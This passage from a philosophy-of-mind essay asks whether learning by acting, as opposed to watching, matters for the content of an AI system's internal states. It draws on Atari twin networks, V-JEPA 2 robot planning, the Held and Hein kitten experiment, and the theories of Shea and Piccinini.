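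The advantage of acting therefore seems to come mostly from the data it provides. A learner that acts tests the moves it is inclined to make, but a learner that only watches can do nearly as well if someone else has tested those moves.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave passive programs the active program's world model. The passive programs still did worse on some tasks, because they also had to learn what to do. So we can't infer from a learner's poor performance that its states fail to track its surroundings. In the Atari example, an estimate of 6 for a move that leads to 2 points looks like a misrepresentation, and a state can't misrepresent unless it has content.

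The passive twin also shows that a learner can be corrected by consequences without acting. It never chooses a move while learning, but rewards and lost points change its settings, as they do in the active twin. If correction by consequences is enough for content, it isn't obvious why the consequences have to follow from the learner's own actions.

### Adding a little robot data

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a network that first learned from more than a million hours of internet video, with no accompanying record of actions. Its developers then used less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video to train a version that predicts the effects of commands sent to a robot.

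Robot arms in two laboratories used the resulting system to pick up and put down objects. A person supplied a picture of the goal, and the system planned movements to reach it. The developers had collected no data from the robots in those laboratories and gave the system no reward or training for the task.

Planning needs some information about commands, because a network that has only watched scenes change has no way to predict what a command will do. But the network got this information from recordings of other robots. *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025) points out that robot recordings can include both what the robot sensed and the commands that moved it, whereas the riding kitten had no access to the walker's commands. These two kinds of help, receiving the commands and choosing them, are easy to confuse:

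| Learner | Receives the commands | Chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Riding kitten | no | no |
| V-JEPA with head-camera video | no | no |
| Passive Atari twin | yes | no |
| V-JEPA 2 after the robot video | yes | no |
| Fang's network | yes | no, they are random |
| Active Atari twin | yes | yes |
| Walking kitten | yes | yes |

The two kittens in Held and Hein's experiment differ in both columns, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The Atari twins differ only in the last column.

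### From learning to content

People cite experiments like these to support three claims: that action improves learning, that a learner can't discover certain variables without acting, and that action is part of what content is.

Good evidence indicates that acting improves learning, and the Atari twins show this most clearly. Learners that only watch can make up much of the difference if their data is broad enough.

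The claim about variables is more complicated. The theorems on interventions count against its simplest version, because they let the learner watch while someone else makes the changes. A better candidate for a variable that requires action is the difference between the world's movement and the learner's own. Suppose a learner turns its head by h degrees while a cup moves by c degrees around it, counting movement to the right as positive. The cup's image then shifts by

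s = c − h

If the image shifts 10 degrees to the left, the cup may have moved left or the head may have turned right. With nothing else in view, the learner needs to know the head's rotation, h, to tell which. It can get h from a recorded command or a sense of balance, without choosing the movement itself. None of these experiments identifies a variable that a learner can discover only by choosing its own actions. To look for one, researchers could train matched twins, as Ostrovski and colleagues did, then compare how well the twins play and use probes to compare what their states encode.

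No result of this kind would establish that action is part of what content is, because a condition can be necessary for acquiring a state with content without being part of what gives the state its content. Kittens also need light to learn to see, but nobody concludes that the content of their visual states consists partly of light.

Suppose instead that an active learner and a spectator end up with identical internal states. If content depends only on structure, both learners' states have the same content. If it depends on a history of successful action, perhaps only the active learner's states have it. On Piccinini's view, it also matters whether the spectator's states have the function of guiding a body. Measuring the spectator's internal states would not settle which view is right.

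Experiments can test whether a state plays the role that a theory requires of a representation. Suppose V-JEPA 2 has a state that tracks a cup's position, and researchers edit that state to correspond to a place 10 centimetres to the left. If the arm then reaches 10 centimetres too far left, its normal success depends on the state matching the cup's position. On Shea's theory, this would be good evidence that the state represents where the cup is. A structuralist could accept the result but say that the state already represented the cup's position when the network had only watched videos. The edit can't settle that disagreement, because both sides expect the arm to miss.
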